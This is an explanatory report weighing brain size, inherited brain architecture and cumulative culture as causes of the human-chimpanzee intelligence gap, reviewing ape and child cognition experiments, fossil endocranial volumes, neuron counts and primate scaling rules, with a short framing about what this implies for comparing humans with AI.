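# Whether human intelligence rests on genetically specified brain architecture, and what that means for comparing humans with machines

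## The question and the distinctions it needs

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about seven million years ago. The human line has since developed language, mathematics, law and spaceflight. Chimpanzees use tools, cooperate and learn from one another, but none of their communities has writing, farming or machinery. The cause of this difference is disputed. One proposed explanation, which this report tests, is that human intelligence rests on genetically specified brain architecture. *Genetically specified* means fixed by the inherited programme of development rather than learned. *Brain architecture* means the layout of areas, cell types, connections and learning rules, as distinct from the amount of tissue.

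Many people who reason about advanced AI argue that machines may come to exceed humans in intelligence as humans exceed chimpanzees. How far that analogy holds depends on what caused the gap between humans and chimpanzees. If the cause was more brain tissue of the same sort, enlarging an artificial system of a known design might produce a similar gap between machines and humans. If it was an inherited brain design, developers may first have to find a comparable design, because size alone would not be enough. If it was accumulated culture, much depends on how fast a machine can absorb what humans already know and add to it. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) write in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that the study of human uniqueness points towards the mechanisms that artificial intelligence would need.

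### Three things called the human advantage

*Human intellectual advantage* is the difference between what humans and other apes achieve by thinking. The phrase combines three quantities that can vary separately. Untaught individual ability is what one person can work out without instruction or tools from other people. Ability to learn from others is what the same person can master when someone demonstrates, explains and corrects. Accumulated achievement is what a society has after many generations have kept and improved what they received.

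For example, hardly anyone who grew up without number words would invent long division, but most ten-year-olds can learn it from a teacher. An engineer who uses it to design a bridge also relies on instruments, tables and theorems that no single person could have produced in a lifetime. Comparing a chimpanzee with a civil engineer therefore measures at once what individuals can invent alone, what they can learn from others, and what they can do with accumulated tools and knowledge.

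Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that the abilities that most set humans apart, such as language, mathematics, logical reasoning and technology, generally have to be acquired, and that the youngest children do not yet have them. The abilities of educated adults are therefore poor evidence of what humans can do untaught. A fairer comparison with apes would need either humans raised without culture, which would be unethical, or apes raised with a good deal of it, which is why psychologists have been so interested in apes raised like children.

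### Four things genes can set

"Genes made the difference" is just as imprecise, because genes can act on at least four things. One is the amount of neural tissue. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the number of neurons in a species' cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, depends on two quantities, the size of the embryo's pool of dividing precursor cells and how long that pool produces neurons.

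Genes can also set the brain's layout and connections: which areas the cortex contains, which cell types fill them and what links to what. Bats, possums and primates differ in their sensory and motor areas. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept those differences as evolved specialisations, but regard the differences between humans and apes as much less profound. One candidate for a human specialisation at the scale of single connections is *SRGAP2C*, a duplicated gene that only humans carry. *Possible roles of deep cortical neurons and oligodendrocytes in the neural basis of human sociality* reports that the gene raises the density of spines, the small outgrowths on which neurons receive signals, and delays maturation in the cortex.

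Learning rules govern how experience strengthens or weakens connections between neurons, how quickly it does so, and which events count as reward. Two brains with the same number of neurons and the same wiring at birth could become very different if only their learning rules differed.

The last item is inborn drives and attention. A newborn's preference for voices over other sounds, or a toddler's tendency to look where an adult is looking, requires no extra brain tissue, but over several years it would change what the child learns. Some theorists who stress culture count joint attention and imitation among the innate human traits; others credit general improvements in learning and memory.

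Brain architecture, as defined above, includes only layout, connections and learning rules. A gene for more brain tissue, or for a stronger interest in what parents do, could therefore explain much of the human advantage even if the architecture claim is false.

### A genetic cause is not a genetic design

A trait has a genetic cause when a difference in genes produces a difference in the trait. Saying that it has a genetic design is a much stronger claim, because it means that the genome specifies the structure of the trait itself. Teaching cannot turn a chimpanzee into a mathematician, so genes must matter somehow, but that would also be true if genes supplied only the capacity and people learned the rest. Cantlon and Piantadosi hold this view. They describe the human change as genetic, innate and rooted in embryonic biology, but deny that any special faculty for grammar or for reading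 other minds explains it.

Suppose a gene does one thing: it keeps cells dividing a little longer in the embryo. The cortex grows from founder cells that line the cavities of the embryonic brain. On the radial unit hypothesis, which *From genes to folds* outlines, these cells begin with a period of symmetric division, in which each founder makes two founders. Later they switch to asymmetric division and make neurons, which migrate outwards to form layers. After *n* symmetric rounds, one founder has become 2ⁿ founders. A mutation that adds one round gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, twice as many, and a mutation that adds two rounds gives four times as many. The mutation carries no information about where the visual areas lie or which neurons connect to which. Whatever laid out the smaller brain also lays out the larger one. (The human neocortex has about twice as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, by the figure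 in *Progenitor diversity during formation of the mammalian neocortex*, which in this idealised arithmetic amounts to a single extra round.)

Chenn and Walsh (2002), in *Regulation of Cerebral Cortical Size by Control of Cell Cycle Exit in Neural Precursors*, came close to this case in mice. They engineered embryos whose neural precursors made a long-lasting form of β-catenin, a protein that helps to regulate cell growth. Midway through the formation of the cortex, about twice the usual proportion of precursors divided again instead of becoming neurons. The surface of the cortex expanded until it buckled into folds, which mice normally lack, without a matching increase in thickness. The cells did not divide measurably faster, and more of them died than usual, so neither faster division nor better survival explains the growth. Young neurons were still in roughly their normal positions, though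 a little more scattered.

These were embryos, so the experiment doesn't show how such a brain would work or whether its long-range connections would form properly. Chenn and Walsh cite a simpler case from other laboratories. Mice without p27Kip1, a regulator of cell division, grow larger bodies and uniformly larger brains, with almost no abnormality other than more numerous and more densely packed cells.

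The human *NOTCH2NL* genes, which have no working version in other apes, act in a similar direction by increasing the number of precursor cells. They sit in a stretch of chromosome 1 that is deleted or duplicated in some people. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that 72% of people with deletions there have an abnormally small head and 42% of those with duplications have an abnormally large one. The same stretch holds other genes that may affect growth, so these percentages do not isolate the effect of *NOTCH2NL*.

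Real genes also have less tidy effects than the idealised one. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, introduced another gene unique to humans into the developing cortex of ferrets. Neuron precursors multiplied, and neuron production continued past its normal end. The extra neurons settled mainly in the upper layers, which form last, and those layers thickened, while the mass of the brain did not change significantly. The longer period of production thus altered the cortex's proportions as well as its number of neurons. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that in a line of mice with the same gene, the neocortex stayed larger into adulthood and cognitive abilities improved. The gene improved cognition without specifying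 particular thoughts.

Brain proportions also change across species. *Evolution of the human brain* reports that as brains get bigger, the period of neuron production lengthens more steeply for the cortex than for the regions beneath it, so the cortex makes up a larger share of large brains. A larger cortical sheet also tends to come with new cortical areas, though *Mapping arealisation of the visual cortex of non-primate species* leaves open whether one of these changes causes the other. Saying that a growth gene leaves the brain's plan alone therefore means that the gene adds no new instructions for layout, even if the large brain is not an exact scaled-up copy of the small one.

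### Brain volume from chimpanzees to living humans

Palaeontologists estimate brain size from fossil skulls by measuring endocranial volume, the space inside the braincase. This overstates brain size somewhat because fluid, membranes and blood vessels fill part of the space. The means below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), and the last column divides each mean by the chimpanzee's.

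| Species | When it lived | Mean volume | Skulls | Multiple of chimpanzee mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 ml | not given | 1.0 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | about 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 | 1.1 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | about 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 ml | 15 | 2.4 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | about 175,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 | 3.5 |
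| *Homo sapiens*, Upper Palaeolithic | late Old Stone Age | 1,499 ml | 29 | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 ml | over 500 | 3.3 |

Writers on AI describe the human brain as both "three times" and "four times" the size of a chimpanzee's. For living people, the measured ratio is about 3.3 by volume, and 3.2 by weight using the 1,350 g and 420 g in *Evolution of the human brain*. Tattersall and colleagues describe a fourfold increase, but theirs is from the earliest members of the human line, whose brains were around 350 ml, to the people of the late Old Stone Age.

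Brain volume varies widely around the average. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers of southern African hominin diversity* gives ranges of 307–461 ml for chimpanzees, 372–623 ml for gorillas and 391–568 ml for adults of *Australopithecus africanus*, a southern African relative of *afarensis*. The *africanus* range falls within the gorilla range, so volume alone would not distinguish an australopithecine skull from a gorilla's.

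Most of the growth in hominin brain size came in about the last two million years. In the 193 fossils that *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* re-examines, cranial capacity stays near or below 500 ml before then and afterwards increases in *Homo*. Researchers disagree about how this increase happened. Tattersall and colleagues see long plateaus, with most increases coinciding with the appearance of new species. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 fossil cranial capacities with models that separate change within a species from differences between species. They found that brain size relative to body size grew gradually within species, and faster in the later ones. Their test is stronger because they accounted for body mass and repeated the analysis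 a thousand times to allow for uncertain dates and family trees. However, it still depends on sorting fossils into the right species, which Tattersall and colleagues think nobody can yet do well.

Brain size and achievement have not increased together. Stone toolmaking began more than 2.6 million years ago, among australopithecines with brains barely larger than an ape's, and no enlargement followed in those species. *Homo sapiens* existed by about 230,000 years ago, yet Tattersall and colleagues date the first signs of symbolic thought to roughly 100,000 years ago. Since the late Old Stone Age the average brain has shrunk by about 11% (Tattersall and colleagues give 12.7%, which is the loss as a share of the smaller, modern figure), while accumulated achievement has grown enormously. Their explanation is that symbolic thought needs less tissue than the intuitive thought it replaced, once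 the brain has the right internal organisation. Fossils cannot confirm the claim about organisation, because wiring leaves no trace. Casts of the braincase yield reliable volumes, but even the pattern of surface folds remains debatable, as *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* explains.

### The size, architecture and culture accounts

On the size account, humans differ from other apes mainly in having more of the same neural tissue. On the architecture account, they differ mainly in inherited changes to how the brain is organised. On the culture account, they differ mainly in learning from one another and building on what earlier generations found. The result, which researchers call cumulative culture, is knowledge and technique beyond what one individual could invent.

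Cantlon and Piantadosi's view is closest to the size account, but it is based on *information capacity* rather than skull volume. They use the term for how much information a mind can store and pass between its systems per unit of time, and they tie it to the number and density of neurons in the cortex. They mainly argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which credit human uniqueness to one inherited faculty. Different researchers have proposed grammar, recursion, the detection of cheats and joint attention, which cannot all be the single cause. A faculty for grammar would also not explain skill with tools. This is a good objection to any single narrow faculty, but a weaker one to changes in architecture that would help in every domain, such as a better learning rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi reject many small adaptations as an unparsimonious explanation, but evolution had several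 million years to make more than one change.

Each definition contains the word "mainly" because the causes can reinforce one another. More brain tissue may have made better learners, and better learners can sustain a culture. Culture may then have supported further brain growth, since stone tools improved the diet and a large brain needs a lot of energy. Püschel and colleagues note that accelerating growth fits such a feedback loop between brain size and sociality, culture, technology or language. Tattersall and colleagues combine all three accounts. In their view, the brain first enlarged, then was reorganised at the origin of *Homo sapiens*, and language was an invention made possible by a brain that was already capable of it.

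When causes multiply in this way, asking what percentage of the advantage each contributes makes little sense. If culture needs capable learners, and capable learners achieve little without culture, then removing either one removes most of the accumulated achievement. We can still ask what would happen if one factor changed and the other two stayed fixed, such as what a chimpanzee would do with three times the cortex on the same plan, or what a human brain of ordinary size would do with no one to learn from. Some of the disagreement also disappears once the proponents of each account say which advantage they are trying to explain, because a theory of untaught ability and a theory of accumulated achievement can both be right.

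### Differences of degree and of kind

Two species differ in degree when both have a capacity but one has more of it, and in kind when only one has it. This distinction is separate from the one between the size and architecture accounts, because a difference of degree in the cause can produce a difference of kind in the effect. Suppose an animal must hold four items in memory at once to notice the pattern in the sequence ABAB. An animal that can hold four will notice it, but one that can hold only three will miss it however long it watches.

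Cantlon and Piantadosi build their theory on thresholds of this sort. Tattersall and colleagues also think modern human thought differs in kind from everything before it, and they trace the difference to reorganisation and language. A task that every human passes and every ape fails therefore fits both explanations. So does a task on which apes manage a simple version of a human skill, since a new design and extra tissue can both improve an old ability.

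## What humans can do that other apes cannot

We can learn more about the human advantage from the pattern of results across many tasks than from the result of any one task. If humans have more general ability, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of problem, but if evolution added particular skills, the margin should be wide on some problems and close to zero on others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving apes and young children the same tasks.

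### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The 106 chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the 32 orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesia. The 105 children were about two and a half years old and lived in a German city. The apes had grown up in close contact with people. A human experimenter tested each participant for a total of three to five hours over several days.

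Ten of the 16 tasks concerned physical objects. Participants had to track a hidden reward as it moved, choose the larger of two quantities, use a noise to locate a reward, or use a stick to pull in something out of reach. The remaining six concerned other individuals, and included copying a demonstrated solution to a puzzle, using someone's gestures to find a hidden reward, and recognising what a person was trying and failing to do. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others see, want or believe *theory of mind*.

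| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees scored equally well on the physical tests, but children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved specialised social skills, which let children learn the rest of their skills from the people around them. They see no support for the idea that humans merely have more general intelligence.

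Both totals depend heavily on a few trials. The social score averages three scales, and the social-learning scale, which had only three trials, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Averaged over the other two scales, the children's lead is about 20 percentage points instead of 38. Children and chimpanzees tied on causality because opposite results cancelled out. Children did better on the three tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as locating a reward by its noise (85% against 61%). Chimpanzees did far better at using the stick (74% against 23%), for which each participant had one attempt. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

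The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, much older than the toddlers they tied with on physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues wanted children who had not yet been to school, which sensibly limits the effects of culture but cannot rule out an inherited advantage in physical reasoning that appears later. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe an advantage that does seem to appear later. In the trap-tube task, the subject uses a probe to push a reward out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. Chimpanzees that master one tube can handle a similar one but not one that looks different. Children approaching four or five quickly learn to cope with rotated and rearranged tubes, but by then they have also had several years of language and teaching.

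Another difficulty is that humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, replacing the human partner with a member of the animal's own species made no significant difference. The apes were also bolder than the children in a separate test of temperament, so shyness does not explain their low scores. But they report that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Breeders have selected dogs for life with people, and nobody thinks this gave them more powerful brains than chimpanzees have. A good social score may therefore owe much to an inherited tendency to watch people and follow their cues, which would be a genetic difference in drives and attention rather than in brain architecture.

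Cantlon and Piantadosi offer a different explanation, in which social learning is hard because it makes heavy demands on general learning ability. Someone who learns by watching has to keep up with the demonstrator and cannot choose when to repeat a step. In one experiment with a puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions from others, but only children aged three to four reproduced the three-stage solution. These demands could also explain part of the gap in the 2007 tests. A general limit less easily explains why chimpanzees matched children on space and quantities but scored 10% on social learning. On balance, the tests support an early human advantage in learning from others, but they do not establish its source.

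The sample also limits how far the result generalises. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that studies of animal cognition often rely on small, uniform groups. For instance, chimpanzees had a reputation for being less socially tolerant than humans until researchers found that chimpanzee groups differ from each other in tolerance by more than the proposed difference between the two species. The 2007 study included an unusually large number of apes, but its chimpanzees came from two sanctuaries and its children from one city.

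### Learning speed

Experiments on learning speed ask how much practice a participant needs before it masters a rule. In *oddity learning*, an animal faces three wooden objects and finds food by tipping over the odd one out. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees reached 90% accuracy after 2,208 trials and monkeys after 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. Chimpanzees thus took about 11 times as many trials as the younger children and 23 times as many as the six-year-olds. (Cantlon and Piantadosi put the younger children's figure at a fifth of the chimpanzees', which does not match their own counts.)

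Evolution is unlikely to have prepared humans specifically for picking out the odd wooden block, so the task suggests a general difference in learning rather than a collection of special skills. Although chimpanzees matched toddlers on physical problems in Herrmann's study, they may still be much slower to learn a new rule from arbitrary objects.

The trial counts cannot show how much of that difference is inherited. Six-year-olds needed fewer than half as many trials as the younger children, and the two groups have the same kind of genes. Brain growth could explain the improvement, but so could experience. A six-year-old has sorted toys, played matching games and heard the words "same" and "different" thousands of times.

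Other tasks show that species can differ in what they learn as well as in how quickly. In *reversal learning*, an animal first learns that object A hides food and B does not, then the experimenter repeatedly swaps them. An animal that has only linked A with food must relearn after each swap, but one that has worked out the rule "if the food isn't there, switch" needs only one wrong choice. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite results for 79 primate species trained to the same standard, in which apes tended to find a general rule while prosimians, the group that includes lemurs, learned a series of separate associations. So apes have some of the rule-learning ability that children show more strongly.

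### Remembering what came first

Humans also seem to be much better than other animals at remembering the order of events. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) combined 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals had to respond to one short sequence, such as a red light followed by a green one, and not to others made from the same stimuli. Rats can learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials, but may need thousands to tell two sequences apart. Pigeons took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85% accuracy on a task where humans exceeded 95% within 25. On another task, macaques reached 70% after 400 trials per sequence, and humans reached 90% after 30.

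Ghirlanda and colleagues propose that animals keep a fading trace of each stimulus and no record of the order. In their model, the strength *m* of a trace rises at the rate *r*ᵤₚ(1 − *m*) while the stimulus is present and falls at the rate *r*_down × *m* once it has gone. Suppose that each light stays on for one second, that this brings its trace 80% of the way to the maximum of 1, and that a trace halves with every second its light is off. The four possible sequences then leave these traces:

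| Sequence | Trace of red | Trace of green | Distance from red–green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Green, green | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Green, red | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Red, red | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

The model represents each pair of traces as a point on a plane. If *d* is the distance between two points, the expected share of correct responses is ½ + *cd*, where *c* is a constant fitted to the data. Red–green should therefore be hardest to tell from green–green and easiest to tell from red–red, and animal experiments show this order of difficulty. Across 68 sets of data, the model's predictions were wrong by 5.9% on average. A memory that recorded position would not produce this pattern, and human learning curves differ little between the discriminations.

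Ghirlanda and colleagues found no reliable difference between animal species in how fast they learned sequences. This fits poorly with a simple version of the size account, under which we would expect steady improvement from rats to monkeys to humans. The pattern looks more like an abrupt change in the human lineage. However, many of the species appeared in only a few experiments, so the analysis could have missed real differences, and it did not explicitly test apes.

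*A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with bonobos, which together with chimpanzees are our closest living relatives. Four bonobos watched a touchscreen turn blue then yellow, yellow then blue, or the same colour twice. They had to press on the left after one of the two-colour orders and on the right after every other sequence. After about 2,370 trials each, they still averaged close to 50% correct, while five students averaged 79% after about 22 trials. The bonobos also had a short memory for a single coloured square. The two that took that test chose the matching colour 85% and 88% of the time with no delay, but did no better than chance after ten seconds. A further test of whether bonobos rely on fading memory traces gave no clear answer, so that model remains unproven for apes.

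Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, argue that such experiments make animals look less capable than they are, because the link between blue followed by yellow and the left button is arbitrary and a bonobo is given no sign that order matters. In their own task, order mattered for a physical reason. An experimenter put a paper towel and food, one after the other, into an opaque tube standing on a box. If the paper towel went in first, it blocked the tube and kept the food within reach; otherwise the food fell into the box and was lost. A chimpanzee that had kept track of the order would point to the tube in the first case and choose a smaller reward elsewhere in the second.

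Of the three chimpanzees that completed the test phase, only one, Masindi, passed, after 324 trials. That is a great improvement on bonobos that had failed after more than 2,000, but it just missed the 300-trial mark that the researchers had set for a substantial improvement. No chimpanzee completed the version without the physical logic, so the study cannot show that the logic helped them.

The results for humans are stronger. Among 239 children aged 3 to 11, those who saw the working tube answered correctly 78% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had to treat the order as an arbitrary code. Children given the code did no better at ten than at three, and they did not match children who saw the tube until age eleven. Adults scored 81% with the tube and 69% with the code. Reindl and colleagues suggest that years of reading, counting and following instructions teach people to look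 for order, and that earlier studies attributed some effects of culture to inheritance. They still find a large gap between humans and chimpanzees. The children had only 12 test trials, so their 52% can't be compared directly with the score of a bonobo that has had 2,000.

Some sensitivity to order also appears long before school. *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* describes an experiment in which seven-month-old infants heard a pattern such as X–Y–X in a run of syllables and recognised it in new syllables. Infants that age have heard plenty of speech but have had no lessons in counting or reading. Humans may therefore inherit an ability to pick up order in sounds and learn only later to look for it elsewhere.

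### A child and a bonobo taught alike

Apes raised like children allow a fairer comparison, and Cantlon and Piantadosi describe one such project. From the age of three months, a child and a bonobo learned to use a keyboard of symbols standing for words and to understand spoken English. The researchers then tested them over nine months, during which the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 morphemes (the smallest meaningful units of language) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15.

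Other apes have done little better. Cantlon and Piantadosi put the average utterance of apes with more than four years of language training at around 1.6 words, which is typical of a two-year-old child, while three-year-olds average three to four. So humans learn more from others even when an ape gets much of the teaching that a child gets, and something inherited must account for a good part of that advantage.

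The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could carry out spoken requests that it had never heard before, and could tell a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water. It had trouble with long requests and with requests that joined two things, such as giving someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that the bonobo could not keep enough items in mind at once. A defender of the architecture account could equally well say that it lacked the machinery for joining two nouns into one phrase. Both explanations predict success with short requests and failure with long ones.

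The comparison also calls for caution because it involved one child and one bonobo, and children differ a good deal in how fast they learn to talk. Even with similar lessons, a child can repeat a word aloud while learning it, which a bonobo cannot do, and may care more about talking. An inherited difference in voice or motivation could therefore slow an ape's progress even if its capacity to learn were the same as a child's.

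The bonobo in this study was Kanzi, who at 39 was also one of the four subjects in the experiment by Lind and colleagues. Across all his trials with the coloured screens he scored about 63%, better than chance but far from mastery. Yet years earlier he had used the word order of spoken requests to decide what to pour into what. This counts against the claim that apes have no usable memory for order, and it fits Reindl and colleagues' suggestion that meaning helps. However, those requests came after years of daily practice, and a listener can sometimes guess what a sentence means from the objects on the table.

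### Chimpanzees and flashed numerals

One result seems to reverse the usual ranking of humans above chimpanzees. In 2007 the researchers Inoue and Matsuzawa published a test of chimpanzees' memory for numerals. The digits 1 to 9 appear at random places on a touchscreen, white squares then cover them, and the chimpanzee has to touch the squares in numerical order. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, reports that a young male called Ayumu could recall five numerals after seeing them for 210 milliseconds. De Waal could not keep track of more than five after staring at the screen for many seconds. He concludes that the chimpanzee is better than humans at this kind of memory.

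The chimpanzees and humans had very different amounts of practice. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the chimpanzees practised for a year, in four weekly sessions of 50 trials each, or about 10,000 trials. They then performed within the human range when five numerals were shown briefly. With six numerals, the chimpanzees were right 65% of the time and the humans 80%. De Waal himself mentions a later study in which people trained on the task and matched Ayumu at five numerals.

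His remaining claim is that Ayumu remembers nine numerals with 80% accuracy, which no human had managed when he wrote. He does not say how long the numerals stayed on the screen, and the score comes from one exceptional animal. One can fairly conclude that some chimpanzees take in a crowded display very quickly, perhaps faster than most people do. That is a narrower skill than working memory, which also includes holding information over a delay and changing it.

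Humans again do better on other memory tests. In a card game where players find pairs by turning over two cards at a time, chimpanzees and macaques struggle to keep track of even four cards, while humans can manage twelve. Lind and colleagues leave the numeral experiments out of their argument about sequences because all the digits appear together. Ayumu has to produce a sequence of touches, but he does not have to remember the order in which anything happened. His success is therefore compatible with the bonobos' failure.

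According to de Waal, Matsuzawa thought it strange that people would train so hard to beat a chimpanzee at one test, but without that training nobody could know whether the difference came from species or practice. The same problem arises with every task on which practised humans beat apes that are new to it.

### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) made one of the boldest claims that humans differ in kind from other animals. Many animals can learn that two things are alike, but on this view only humans can see that the relation between one pair matches the relation between another, as in "A is to A as B is to B". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that if understanding causes, thinking about one's own thoughts, reading other minds and inventing new techniques all depend on comparing relations, a single new ability could account for the human lead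 in all of them.

The usual test is *relational matching*. The participant sees a pair of identical shapes, say two circles, and then chooses between a pair of squares and a triangle paired with a star. Neither choice contains a circle, so the squares are correct only because they are the same as each other. If the first pair is a circle and a cross, the mismatched pair is correct.

Cantlon and Piantadosi report that apes usually fail such tests, but so do many children under five. Children under four can pass if someone gives them words for the relations, and chimpanzees can pass if they have learned tokens for "same" and "different". The tokens make the task easier because two circles and two squares both call up the token for "same", so the animal only has to match one token with another. Whether this counts as reasoning about relations depends on the definition. Humans rely on words in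 the same way, so a definition strict enough to exclude the chimpanzees would also exclude much of human thought.

Crows have passed relational matching with shapes, colours and sizes, although they learned less readily than apes. They are a harder problem for the claim because no bird should pass if the test requires a faculty that only humans have. Cantlon and Piantadosi compare the apes' performance on the task with a three-year-old child's.

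Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's side can still reply that a bird could pass by noticing that two squares look more uniform than a triangle and a star, and choosing the picture that is as uniform as the sample. It would then be comparing how two pictures look rather than how two relations correspond. A better test would use relations that nobody can see. For example, a dog goes with a doghouse as a bird goes with a birdhouse, but pictures of the four need not look alike. Crows that match shapes have not shown that they can match relations of this kind. Their success disproves the claim that only humans can pass the standard test, but not the narrower claim that only humans can match abstract relations.

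Failing the test also does not prove that an ape cannot compare relations. Reindl and colleagues describe experiments where four-year-olds passed after practicing a simpler matching game, without any spoken explanation. Other four-year-olds did much better when the pairs belonged to a story about cause and effect. These children could already compare relations but tended to match the objects instead. An ape that fails may have the same habit, and it has had no such games or stories to change it.

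## Brain size and the number of neurons

Behavioural tests alone cannot show whether an ape fails a task because it has a smaller brain or a different kind of brain. Researchers can test the size account anatomically. If it is right, a human brain should contain far more neurons than an ape's and otherwise look like any large primate brain. Weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Elephants and several whales have heavier brains than humans, and a cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's.

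Researchers long accounted for the larger brains of elephants and whales by adjusting for body size. The *encephalization quotient* divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for an animal of its size. Humans score between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal. But Herculano-Houzel (2009) points out in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that capuchin monkeys have much higher quotients than gorillas and do worse on cognitive tests. She proposes that the absolute number of neurons matters, regardless of body size.

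### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

Neurons are packed much more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so researchers can't count the neurons in one patch and multiply to get the total. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent got around this with a method called the *isotropic fractionator*. A researcher cuts out a brain region and grinds it up in detergent, which breaks each cell's outer membrane but leaves the nucleus whole, as *All brains are made of this* explains. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells.

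Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid. The researcher then stains a small sample, counts the nuclei under a microscope and finds what share carry NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons. Suppose half of a cortex yields 1,000 ml of liquid with 40 million nuclei per ml, and a fifth of the nuclei carry NeuN. That half then contains 1,000 × 40 million × 0.2, or 8 billion, neurons.

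A few types of neuron lack NeuN, but according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, they are too rare to affect the totals for large regions. The method's results also agree with those of older methods. In one chimpanzee, a microscope count from one hemisphere and a count from dissolved tissue from the other both gave about 675 million neurons for the main visual area. However, the detergent destroys every connection, so these counts show how many neurons there are but not whether the human brain is wired differently.

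The table draws on *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* for the macaque's whole brain and on *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* for the macaque's and gorilla's cortex. The other counts are Herculano-Houzel's.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about a third of human | about a third of human | 9 billion (estimate) |
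| Chimpanzee | about 420 g | 27 billion (prediction) | 6 to 8 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 70–80 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Capybara (a rodent) | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |

The figures for apes are less secure than those for monkeys. Herculano-Houzel describes cell counts from the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, in orangutans and one gorilla. She used those counts to predict the sizes of the cerebellum and cortex, and the predictions matched the real sizes. In *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) conclude that these apes follow the same rules as other primates. The gorilla's cortical total therefore depends partly on the assumption one would like to test, that gorillas follow those rules. For the chimpanzee, Neuroscience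 News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) gives six to seven billion cortical neurons, while a paper on the elephant brain by the same research group gives eight. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, sampled the cortex directly at 742 places, but in a single animal.

### A scaled-up primate brain

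A *scaling rule* relates a brain's mass, *M*, to its number of neurons, *N*, by the formula *M* = *aN*ᵇ, where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the species in one group. In rodents *b* is 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons has 10¹·⁵⁵, or about 35, times the mass. In primates *b* is 1.056, and the same increase multiplies the mass by about 11. The exponents differ because rodent neurons become larger as they become more numerous, while primate neurons stay about the same size.

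A capybara's brain has 1.6 billion neurons and weighs 75 g. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, 53.75 times as many, would weigh 75 × 53.75¹·⁵⁵ g, or about 36 kg. (Herculano-Houzel gets 35 kg from a curve fitted to several rodents.) No known animal has a brain heavier than about 9 kg. A capuchin monkey's brain has 3.7 billion neurons and weighs 52 g. By the primate rule, a brain with 23.2 times as many neurons, again 86 billion, would weigh 52 × 23.2¹·⁰⁵⁶ g, or about 1.44 kg. The human brains in Herculano-Houzel's comparison weighed 1.51 kg on average.

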